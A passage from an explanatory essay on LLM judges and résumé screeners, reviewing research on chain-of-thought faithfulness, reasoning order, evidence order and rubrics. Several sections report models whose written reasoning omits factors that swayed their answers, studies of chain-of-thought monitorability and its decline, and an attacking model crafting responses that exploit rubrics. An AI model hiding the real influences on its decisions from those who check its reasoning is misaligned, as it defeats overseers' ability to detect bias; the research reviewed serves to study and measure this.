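Datta and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. Stopping Qwen3-4B when the probe was confident enough saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Saving 1,000 tokens on the mathematics problems lowered accuracy by about four points. The activations evidently contain information about whether the answer has settled, and this information may not appear in the reasoning text.

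These results only partly support the claim that models decide early. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure recorded only the most probable option, so a model that moved from 55% to 95% in favour of B would count as never having changed. Reasoning may still be useful even though it leaves most answers unchanged, particularly if the answers it does change are in difficult cases. Judging whether it improves decisions requires examining those changed answers.

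A hiring decision has no obvious place in the table. It resembles choosing a tool because the model picks from a short list, but it also resembles a calculation if the verdict depends on adding up several pieces of evidence. Datta and colleagues did not test decisions about people. An operator with access to the reasoning could run the same procedure on matched résumés to see whether a gap between two names is already present in the immediate answers or appears during the reasoning.

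### Influences that the reasons leave out

A chain of thought can help produce a verdict and still omit some of what influenced it. The standard way to check for omissions is to put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the answer is probably A, and measure how much more often the model picks A. Researchers then read the reasoning given for the answers that followed the hint. If the hint changed the answers but the reasoning seldom mentions it, the stated reasons are incomplete.

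Turpin and colleagues (2023) established this line of work, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended it to newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). In both studies, models followed hints, often without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in Qwen3-8B's answers to exam-style questions with hints. The experiment also partly supports asking for reasons. Qwen3 models chose the hinted option much less often when they reasoned first than when they answered at once, and the Gemma models chose it as often or less often. Reasoning first therefore reduced the influence of hints that shouldn't have counted, though the written reasoning was an unreliable guide to the influence that remained.

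In 2025, Emmons and colleagues criticized hint experiments because the questions are usually easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning. The chain of thought may then just justify an answer the network had already computed, so it's not surprising that the real cause is missing. Emmons and colleagues argued that when a model needs the chain of thought to do a task, the relevant considerations have to appear in it, as they did in their own experiments.

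Bürger and colleagues tested that argument with medical diagnosis. In one task, the model had to diagnose a patient with one of ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts, including age, sex, medication and laboratory values. They kept only the cases where the model, forced to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%, so it couldn't have known the answer first and justified it afterwards.

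They then removed one fact at a time, much as in a paired test, and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with the fact and without it. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct diagnoses with the fact in the prompt and $p_0$ the share without it. When the fact helps,

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is a lower bound on the proportion of correct answers that the fact influenced. Suppose the model is right in 50% of runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers owe something to the patient's sex, so R is 20%. If the reasoning uses sex as a reason in only 1% of the correct answers, it discloses at most a twentieth of the influence.

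In the real data, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a record entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone). The reasoning almost never relied on either. To measure this, Bürger and colleagues had another language model label each chain of thought, separating facts that the reasoning only repeated from facts it relied on. The model's labels agreed with their own labels about 93% to 95% of the time. On a second task, with 48 possible diagnoses, age and sex again had effects that the reasoning mostly left out.

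A follow-up experiment tested how the unstated facts affected the answer. Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought written without the fact, kept the text and its activations unchanged, and inserted the fact only for the computation of the final answer. If the fact acted directly on the answer, most of its effect should have reappeared. Only about 7% of the effect reappeared for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine entry, so the rest came through the chain of thought. The patient's sex changed what the model wrote, which in turn changed the diagnosis, even though the text hardly mentioned sex. How this happens is an open question. Sex might make the model a little more likely to dwell on one laboratory value than another, with each step looking reasonable by itself.

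A patient's sex can be a good reason to prefer one diagnosis, so the model wasn't necessarily reasoning badly. But its written reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on it to learn which facts affected the diagnosis. If a screener's reasoning worked the same way, an employer could read a thousand rationales about SQL and testing and find no sign that sex affected who got through.

The evidence is limited to models with at most 31 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones probably have, and to tasks that don't involve hiring. The method measures a fact's influence over many runs and can't identify which individual answers the fact affected. It also can't detect when a model falsely names a fact as an influence, because a model that listed every fact would get a perfect score. An instruction such as "list everything that affected your decision" might therefore produce longer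 lists without making them more accurate.

How easily a reader can spot reliance on a hint also varies with the task. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that write out their reasoning with models that carry it in activations. Detection depended less on that difference than on the monitor's access to the model's internals and on the task, for example on whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that supports it. A step that comes from a hint may stand out in a sum, which has few valid derivations. I expect hidden influences to be harder to spot in a rejection letter, because many different reasons could support the decision.

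### Controlling the reasoning, and whether it will stay readable

An operator might try to fix the problem with a further instruction, such as "consider only the listed skills in your reasoning". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether such instructions work, using 13 reasoning models and more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lower case. Frontier models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their chains of thought. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

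Automatic prompt search raised compliance on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. This is a known risk of tuning a prompt to a test set.

The researchers welcome the low scores because a model that can't write its reasoning in lower case on request will probably also have trouble hiding a bad motive there. The same result is discouraging for an operator who hopes to steer the reasoning. But the comparison is loose, since most of these instructions concern style. Whether a model obeys an instruction to avoid the word "nationality" doesn't show how much weight it gives nationality.

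The information in a chain of thought also depends on how developers build the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines *monitorability*, or how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. It measures this indirectly, by tracking how much the model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control its reasoning when told to. The first measure is relevant because a model that doesn't need to write out its steps need not reveal them.

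A model's ability to do without written reasoning and its control over that reasoning can both rise as models improve. The ability to do without it increases as the base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lowering it is the main aim of the first stage of training. Some changes to the network's architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs, and training on text written by other models can both increase control over the reasoning. But in the earlier OpenAI test, one small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the training. The November study calls its measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more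 capable.

Two other sources report the same trend. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

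Reasoning text is still worth reading because a monitor that sees it can catch misbehaviour far better than one that sees only actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Misbehaviour such as cheating on a programming task takes planning, which tends to leave traces in the text, but a slight preference for some applicants needs no planning and so may leave no trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can also train models for fuller disclosure, but an operator who only writes prompts can't do this.

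An instruction to reason before the verdict therefore affects the decision itself and can improve it, as the weaker effect of hints on Qwen3 suggests. The stated reasons are useful to an employer mainly when they reveal a problem. If a rationale counts a foreign surname against an applicant, the employer has grounds for an investigation. But even a thousand rationales that never mention surnames are only weak evidence that surnames had no effect, so the employer still has to change the names and compare the verdicts.

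## Experiments on order: reasons before or after the verdict, and the sequence of evidence

The usual advice for using a model as a judge is to ask for the reasons before the verdict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its documentation to have the model think before deciding on a score, and then to discard the reasoning. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a judge prompt that asks for an explanation in one pair of tags, followed by the answer in another.

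The advice to ask for reasons before the verdict has a sound basis, since only reasons written before the verdict can influence it. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) gives the example of asking whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which many models of the time got wrong. A model that began with the wrong answer would often then give reasons to support it. But experiments have found that writing the reasons first can make verdicts worse as well as better.

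### Reasons first or verdict first

Whether a model gives its reasons before or after a score can change the score. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four versions of OpenAI's GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues for faults such as repetition and contradiction, on a scale where 10 meant severe problems. In one output format, a version of GPT-4 gave a mean score of 3.13 when the prompt asked for a score alone, 3.26 when the score came before the reasons, and 5.34 when the reasons came first. The reasons were similar in both orders. A later version of GPT-4 gave no higher a mean score with the reasons first (7.54) than with the score first (7.69).

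The later version's score also moved by more than half a point when the prompt asked for reasons *after* the score, up in one output format and down in the other. The reasons couldn't have affected a score that came before them, but the request for them could have, because it was already in the prompt. Chen and colleagues didn't compare any of the scores with human ratings, so their results show that the scores change but not which order produces better judgments.

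Xie did measure accuracy, using four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The two orders led to the same answer on 66% to 90% of questions, depending on the model and the set, and some of the disagreement was probably random. Neither order was consistently more accurate. Llama-3.1-70B scored 82% on a broad academic exam with reasons first and 76% with the answer first, but on questions that invite common misconceptions it scored 66% with reasons first and 69% with the answer first. Xie suggests that reasoning first helps with problems that take several steps, while answering first favours common sense. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude said that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but chose "at night" after reasoning through vampire lore.

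The best evidence for reasoning before the verdict comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, by Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025). They had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, using the same prompt with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has four billion weights, from 79% to 90%. On the hardest conversations, its accuracy rose from 60% to 79%. When the two responses swapped places, the model kept its verdict 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without. Reasoning also reduced the effect of other irrelevant changes, such as a remark that most people preferred one response. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, did slightly worse than chance on the hardest conversations in either mode, so reasoning didn't make up for a lack of ability.

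Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, got a different result with short critiques. Their judges decided whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a given criterion, such as advising a hospital visit for unconsciousness. The judges gave a critique then a verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict then a critique.

Some of the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues used judges' verdicts as rewards to train small models to write better answers, then had a much larger model grade those answers. They tested 16 settings, combining two answer-writing models, two judges and four test sets. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best answer-writers in 12 settings, counting two ties. This order was best or tied for best in all eight settings with the smaller judge, which had three billion weights, but in only four of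 eight with the judge of 20 billion weights. The size of the gap also varied. Switching from critique first to verdict first raised the grade from 0.302 to 0.346 on one science test, far more than the variation between runs, but only from 0.260 to 0.261 on one medical test.

Accuracy matters more directly to someone running a screener. Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote of three stronger models as the right answer and found that verdict first was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. But it also produced more yes verdicts than critique first, both when the answer met the criterion and when it didn't. At least part of the difference is therefore a shift toward yes verdicts, which counts as output shape. The critique also supported the verdict more often when it came second, but we would expect that from a model justifying an answer it has already written.

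Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor critique anchors the verdict. If a weak judge begins by misreading the answer, its verdict must either follow from the misreading or contradict it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives this idea some support. Fourteen judges assessed answers with and without an explanation attached, and on average a plausible explanation made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when there was an explanation. When a judge had called an answer definitely incorrect, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for an empty explanation. These explanations came with the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that judges are misled by their own bad reasons.

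Jayarao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested different things, so their results are compatible. Qwen3's reasoning mode comes from training and produces a long text in which the model can revise its initial judgment. A critique of a few sentences may commit the model to one side almost immediately. A reasoning model reasons before it writes the visible answer, so the order of the fields in that answer probably matters less. With a small model that has no such training, an operator can only guess that putting the reasons first will help, and should test it on cases with known answers.

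### Writing down the evidence in a separate step

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a stricter arrangement, in which the model must write down its evidence before stating a preference. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair covering the same document. In most of the tests, a single language model had written the two summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 of them to be ties and the other 92.

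The experiment then added misleading labels. One label attributed a summary to a language model, and the other attributed its rival to older software that picks out existing sentences. Since the texts stayed the same, any systematic change in the verdicts had to come from the labels. Tapwal and colleagues ran the comparison without labels, with what they call true labels, with the labels swapped, and with credible-looking badges that carried no information. In a final test, the model judged with swapped labels, then learned the true ones and judged again. ("True" is a loose term for pairs in which a language model wrote both summaries.)

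The study compared three protocols. The direct prompt asked the model to say which summary was better overall and to explain briefly. The criteria-named prompt also told the model to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third protocol, called Proof-Before-Preference, split the task into steps. The model first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, and gave no verdict. The notes were then locked, and the model used only those notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The totals determined the verdict.

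The table gives the range across the five models. "Summary 1" is the one that the true labels attributed to a language model.

| | Direct prompt | Criteria named | Evidence locked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties, no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties, true labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Summary 1 preferred, no labels | 46–55% | 10–21% | 3–9% |
| Summary 1 preferred, true labels | 75–100% | 66–92% | 4–9% |
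| Verdicts changed after the true labels replaced the swapped ones | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

The numbers in the last row are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. With the evidence locked, the models nearly always called a tie, so they had few verdicts to change. The high figures for the other two protocols are also odd. With the direct prompt, Mistral-7B preferred summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were true or swapped. Yet 76% of its verdicts changed when the true labels replaced the swapped ones. If the tests used the same pairs, most verdicts moved away from the summary that Mistral always chose when it saw the true labels from the start. The correction itself may have caused the changes, as if it meant the first answer was wrong.

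The first two rows are better evidence for locking, because both protocols produced mostly ties without labels. Adding labels cut Gemma's ties from 840 to 215 under the criteria-named prompt, but only from 937 to 925 when the evidence was locked. The two people who checked these pairs also judged a tie to be the right answer for most of them. But there is no evidence here that a judge with locked notes still picks the better summary when one is clearly better. Tapwal and colleagues compared language-model summaries with much weaker ones, but they don't break those results down by protocol.

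They also padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 9% to 14% of verdicts towards the padded summary under the criteria-named prompt, 4% to 11% under the direct prompt and at most 2% with locked evidence. The padding was therefore more effective when the prompt named the criteria, perhaps because they gave the model a ready-made reason, such as completeness, to prefer the longer text.

These numbers have no confidence intervals, and the models are small by current standards. The locked protocol also adds quotations, numerical scores and extra steps that the others lack. We can't tell from the experiment which of these produced the result, or whether a larger model would need any of them.

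### Asking for an order and enforcing it

Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria-named prompt as making the model reason about the criteria before deciding, but their printed template puts the verdict field before the explanation, as the direct prompt does. A model that filled in this template as written would have decided first, so the prompt's poor results are little evidence about whether reasons should come first.

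*BoRP* (2026) prints a prompt with the same mismatch. Its numbered steps tell the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output format puts the score first. The paper's caption calls this the "Score-then-Reason" prompt, which is accurate because the format determines what the model writes first. An operator can check for this mismatch by reading a few raw outputs.

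A model may not put its verdict first even when the prompt clearly asks it to. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judge models whose answers should open with a letter for the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges opened with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, while two other models did so on fewer than 3%. Software can enforce the order by reading the verdict from the probabilities for the first token, even if the model was about to write something else. On pairs where the model wasn't about to give a verdict, this method returned whichever response came first in the prompt. It shifted the measured position bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions, so an operator who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

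A safer way to make the model give reasons before the verdict is to split the work into two calls. The first call returns notes and has no place for a verdict. The program saves the notes and includes them in the second call, which returns the verdict. The second call can't change the saved notes, and the operator decides what else it includes. In hiring, for example, it could include notes on the applicant's skills but leave out the résumé and the name.

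But removing the name only at the second step may be too late. In the medical experiments described earlier, most of the effect of a patient's sex on the diagnosis came through the written reasoning, though the reasoning hardly ever mentioned the patient's sex. If a model has seen the name, its notes could be biased in the same way, dwelling on one applicant's gaps and another's achievements. The name should therefore be removed before the first call, along with other details that reveal the same information.

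### The order of the evidence

The order in which a model reads the evidence can also change its verdict. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read both blocks and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In roughly half of the trials, the model also gave a provisional rating after the first block.

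For comparison, Bessis and colleagues used the results of an earlier experiment with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. The table shows the mean final ratings.

| | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, final rating only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with provisional rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, final rating only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
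| GPT-5.2, with provisional rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, final rating only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with provisional rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt given two pieces of evidence is the same whichever comes first. But GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all gave more weight to the last block of evidence. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o, and smaller than for people. Bessis and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that models may learn this from ordinary writing, where later statements are often updates or conclusions.

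Asking for a provisional rating increased the order effect in all three groups and raised GPT-4o's ratings whichever block came last. This matters when designing staged procedures. A company might, for example, screen applicants on their résumés, record a score, and then add a work sample. The first step of Proof-Before-Preference partly avoids this risk because it collects notes and forbids a verdict. However, Bessis and colleagues didn't test asking an unrelated question between the two blocks, so any extra answer might have a similar effect.

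They also tried three changes to the standing instructions, which asked the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating with specific details of the case. The order effect remained under every prompt. With GPT-4o, the request for careful reasoning reduced the effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, and the other two made no reliable difference. With GPT-5.2, the request to be ready to justify the rating increased the effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it, and the other two made no reliable difference.

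The models had to reply with a number and no other text, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of giving reasons before the verdict. Telling a model to reason carefully is a weak intervention when it has nowhere to write its reasoning. The design also can't separate the effect of the evidence's order from the effect of its distance from the question at the end of the prompt.

*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tested a more specific instruction, which did no better. Models received an image and a description that contradicted each other, and they relied more on the image when it came last. Telling them to prioritize the image when the two conflicted left the order effect at 89% to 145% of its original size, so it grew in some tests. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in simulated legal disputes, reversing the order of the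 parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. In almost all cases, this was well above the variation between runs of a prompt without arguments.

### Averaging over orders

If wording doesn't remove an order effect, an operator can run the same case in several orders and average the scores. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, give a formula that shows what this does. They study models that score several documents in one prompt, as a screener might score 20 résumés together. Let x be the set of documents and π the order in which they appear. The score is then

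$$f(x,\pi) = \mu(x) + \delta(x,\pi),$$

where μ is the average score over all possible orders and δ is the part that depends on the order. By definition, δ averages to zero. With two blocks of evidence there are only two orders, so running both and taking the mean removes δ completely, apart from the randomness of the output. Twenty résumés have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so the operator has to pick a few at random. Averaging K random orders divides the typical size of δ by the square root of K. Ten orders cost ten times as much as one and still leave about a third of the original effect.

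The remaining order effect can matter when a score determines who gets through. Frohmann and colleagues compared five trained scorers that were almost equally good at ranking documents. When they reshuffled the documents, the overlap between the sets that passed a fixed threshold was only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the scorer, where 1 would mean the same documents passed every time. None of the prompt changes they tried solved the problem. A model they had trained to score documents consistently across orders was more stable in a single run than untrained models were when averaged over ten runs.

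Always using the same order is easier, but it only hides the effect. If the incriminating evidence always came last, every defendant would get the same treatment, but GPT-4o would rate all of them as guiltier than if that evidence came first.

Averaging over orders does not change μ, so any bias in μ remains. If a surname lowers an applicant's score by the same amount in every order, it lowers the average by that amount too. GPT-4o's ratings show this with a different bias, the effect of a provisional rating. Averaged over the two orders, its mean rating was about 4.2 without the provisional rating and 5.1 with it, although the evidence was the same.

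Varying the order of one part of a prompt can remove only the bias caused by that part's order. Besides the documents, a prompt may contain a list of criteria and a list of possible scores, and the order within each list can matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested prompts that scored texts on several criteria at once, and found that a criterion's place in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. A judge corrected for the order of the possible scores could still be biased by the order of the criteria.

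Repeating the judgment also helps little when a model makes the same mistakes each time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the items in one benchmark with a single vote and on 48.2% with a majority vote of five. Better judges depended less on the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

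For a yes-or-no decision, running both orders also shows which cases depend on the order. If an applicant passes in one order and fails in the other, averaging the two results decides the case by a small margin and gives no reason to think the decision is right. The operator can send such cases to a person. The decision may still be wrong when both orders agree, so running both orders can't replace a paired test for the influence of names or other irrelevant facts.

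## Experiments on rubrics

When a screener gives an applicant 70 out of 100, it has combined the whole résumé into one impression, and nobody can see how much SQL contributed. A rubric is meant to replace that impression with separate judgments, one for each criterion, and then add them up:

$$s = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n.$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the applicant meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The table shows how two invented applicants for the backend engineering job score on a short rubric. The first four criteria are requirements and the last two are extras.

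| Criterion | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backend experience | 3 | yes | yes |
| REST APIs | 2 | yes | yes |
| SQL | 2 | yes | no |
| Automated testing | 2 | yes | yes |
| Docker (packaging software) | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Caching | 0.5 | no | yes |
| **Weighted score** | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| **Criteria met** | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Applicant A meets every requirement and wins 9 points to 8. If all six criteria counted equally, B would win 5 to 4 even though B doesn't know SQL. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns against equal weights for this reason. In its example, a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

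A rubric's effect also depends on whether the model or a program adds up the points. If the model only labels each criterion and a program computes the total, a missing SQL label lowers the total by exactly two points, and the company can change the decision rule by changing a weight. The company then controls much more than the format of the output, although the change happens in the program, not the model. If the model reads the weights and returns its own total, there is no guarantee that it applies them.

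Either way, the model still has to decide whether the résumé shows SQL experience. The experiments below are mostly about judgments of that kind.

### Stricter or more accurate

Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, used six models to grade written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. The course had 36 written-answer questions, each with one to four criteria worth a set number of points. Some rubrics also needed a formula to calculate the score. One gave half a point for each of two parts of the answer and a quarter point for a partial answer. Without a formula, a complete answer could have matched all three criteria and earned 1.25 points out of 1.

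Teaching assistants marked 670 of the answers, and their marks served as the standard. When the prompt included the rubric and up to ten graded examples, five of the models agreed with the teaching assistants on roughly 85% to 90% of the criteria, and the smallest model agreed on 75%. These figures may be slightly too high because the course staff had used the same answers to refine the rubrics.

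Poličar and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time. The models became stricter with only the rubric, crediting fewer criteria than the assistants did, and more lenient with only the examples. With both, they fell in between. Accuracy was similar under all three prompts, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This suggests that the prompts mainly changed the threshold for giving credit, as "be strict" changed the threshold in the earlier hiring example.

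Hard and open-ended questions were an exception. On these, the models did markedly worse with examples alone, probably because students' answers varied too much for ten examples to cover. The rubric seems to have both made the models stricter and given them information about what to look for.

*PReMISE* treats one model with two rubrics as two evaluators. It compared rubrics from six methods, including its own, by how often a judge using them preferred the response that people had preferred. Average accuracy ranged only from 65% to 69%. The smallest of the three judge models was less accurate with one of the study's strongest rubrics than with no rubric.

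The rubrics differed more in how easy they were to exploit. An attacking model wrote responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, such as a fluent customer-service answer that invents a 60-day return period. Depending on the rubric, 30% to 52% of these attempts succeeded. Rewording one set of criteria lowered the rate from 46% to 36% and left accuracy on ordinary pairs at 65%. Some of the drop may again be due to a change in threshold, since the permitted edits included caps on the maximum score.

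*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether judges can tell a new standard from new wording. The judges read records of what AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had done, and labelled each record safe or unsafe under a written policy. In some versions of the policy, the researchers changed the standard, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". In others, they changed only the wording, by turning active sentences into passive ones, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that these rewrites kept the meaning.

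Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the four judges did respond to the standard. Rewrites with the same meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the same prompt was run again. Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as similar in strength, but their numbers don't support that. Still, a 9% change is large for an edit that should have no effect.

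When harmless rewrites of the policy changed verdicts, between 18% and 43% of those changes were in clear cases, where the strict and lenient human labels agreed. The researchers deliberately made half of their sample ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the full collection, so clear cases would probably account for a larger share of the changes in ordinary use. The verdicts of a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more after the rewrites than they usually do from run to run.

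An operator comparing two rubrics can separate a change in strictness from other changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing judges at their default thresholds compares arbitrary points on two different curves. It recommends asking the model for a graded score and applying a cutoff outside the model. An employer could score the same applicants under both rubrics, set each cutoff so that 20% pass, and compare who passes. If the same people pass under both, the new rubric changed only the strictness.

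The cutoff has to be specific to the model. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score out of 100 that best matched each model's own yes-or-no verdicts on résumés. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so MiniMax-M3 usually shortlisted a résumé it had scored at 60, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually rejected one it had given the same score.

### Reversing the criterion

If a rubric controls the decision rule, reversing a criterion should usually reverse the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using medical conversations and criteria written by clinicians. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

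In their first experiment, they trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion's text alone, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on yes verdicts and on no verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Criteria containing words such as "fail" and "not" tended to receive a no.

This is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. In hiring, "has used a computer" would nearly always get a yes and "has designed a database engine" nearly always a no, so anyone could predict most of a perfect judge's verdicts without reading a résumé. The text of a criterion should therefore carry some information about the verdict. It becomes a problem if the judge relies on that information instead of on the response.

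In a more direct test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the response fixed and had another model reverse the criterion. The judge's verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another. In nearly all the other cases, the judge answered "no" both times. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because a response can fail both a criterion and its apparent opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose satisfies neither "states the correct dose" nor "states a wrong dose".

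In the other experiment, the judge applied the same criterion to two responses, one written to meet it and one written to violate it. It got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the other 44%. A judge that tossed a coin for each response would get both right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time, so this judge's verdicts depended partly on the responses, but it was far from reliable. Another small model wrote the test responses, and although the researchers inspected them, some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

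A current commercial model would probably do much better. An employer can still use the design by reversing "has at least three years of experience" to "has less than three years of experience" and counting how many labels change. For a clear-cut fact like this one, a model that answers no to both versions must be wrong about one of them.

### The order of the scores

A rubric that asks for a score from 1 to 5 usually lists a description of each score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats choosing a score as a multiple-choice question and tests whether models favour certain positions in the list. Six models scored texts from four collections using ten orders of the five descriptions. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a model with no preference for position would choose each one 20% of the time.

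When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose whichever score was listed last 31% of the time and whichever was listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. The preferred position therefore depends on the model, and no single order suits all models.

To see whether this affects decisions, the study ranked four candidate responses to each prompt twice, once by scores averaged over the ten orders and once by scores averaged over ten runs in the usual order. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for any one place on average, yet its top candidate still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. When candidates are close, even small shifts in their scores can change the winner.

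In the study's tests, changing the order of the criteria shifted a criterion's average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options left their order-based preference at 99% of its original strength. Asking them to check step by step reduced it to 92%, and showing them a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it to 66%. Averaging over different orders worked better. Ten orders improved agreement with human ratings, three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and running the same order ten times gave only 8%.

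### Wording, layout and earlier scores

A rubric should also make a judge less sensitive to how applicants present themselves, since its criteria concern what applicants can do. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, using 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. They wrote each résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant summaries, as paragraphs, in polished prose, and with the scrambled layout that often results from extracting text from a document. An automatic check rejected versions that had lost or gained relevant facts. Six small open models then scored each résumé separately against a rubric for the occupation.

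Changing the presentation of both candidates in a pair changed the comparison between them in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, put the stronger candidate ahead in 78% of the pairs that had one, but 29.6% of its comparisons still changed. Some of these changes are harmless, because the candidates in a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and a move into or out of a tie also counted as a change. The order of the candidates can't explain the result, because the models never saw two résumés together.

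Information about past decisions can also shift the scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models use a rubric to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4. Each text was the same in every condition.

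Scores fell for seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

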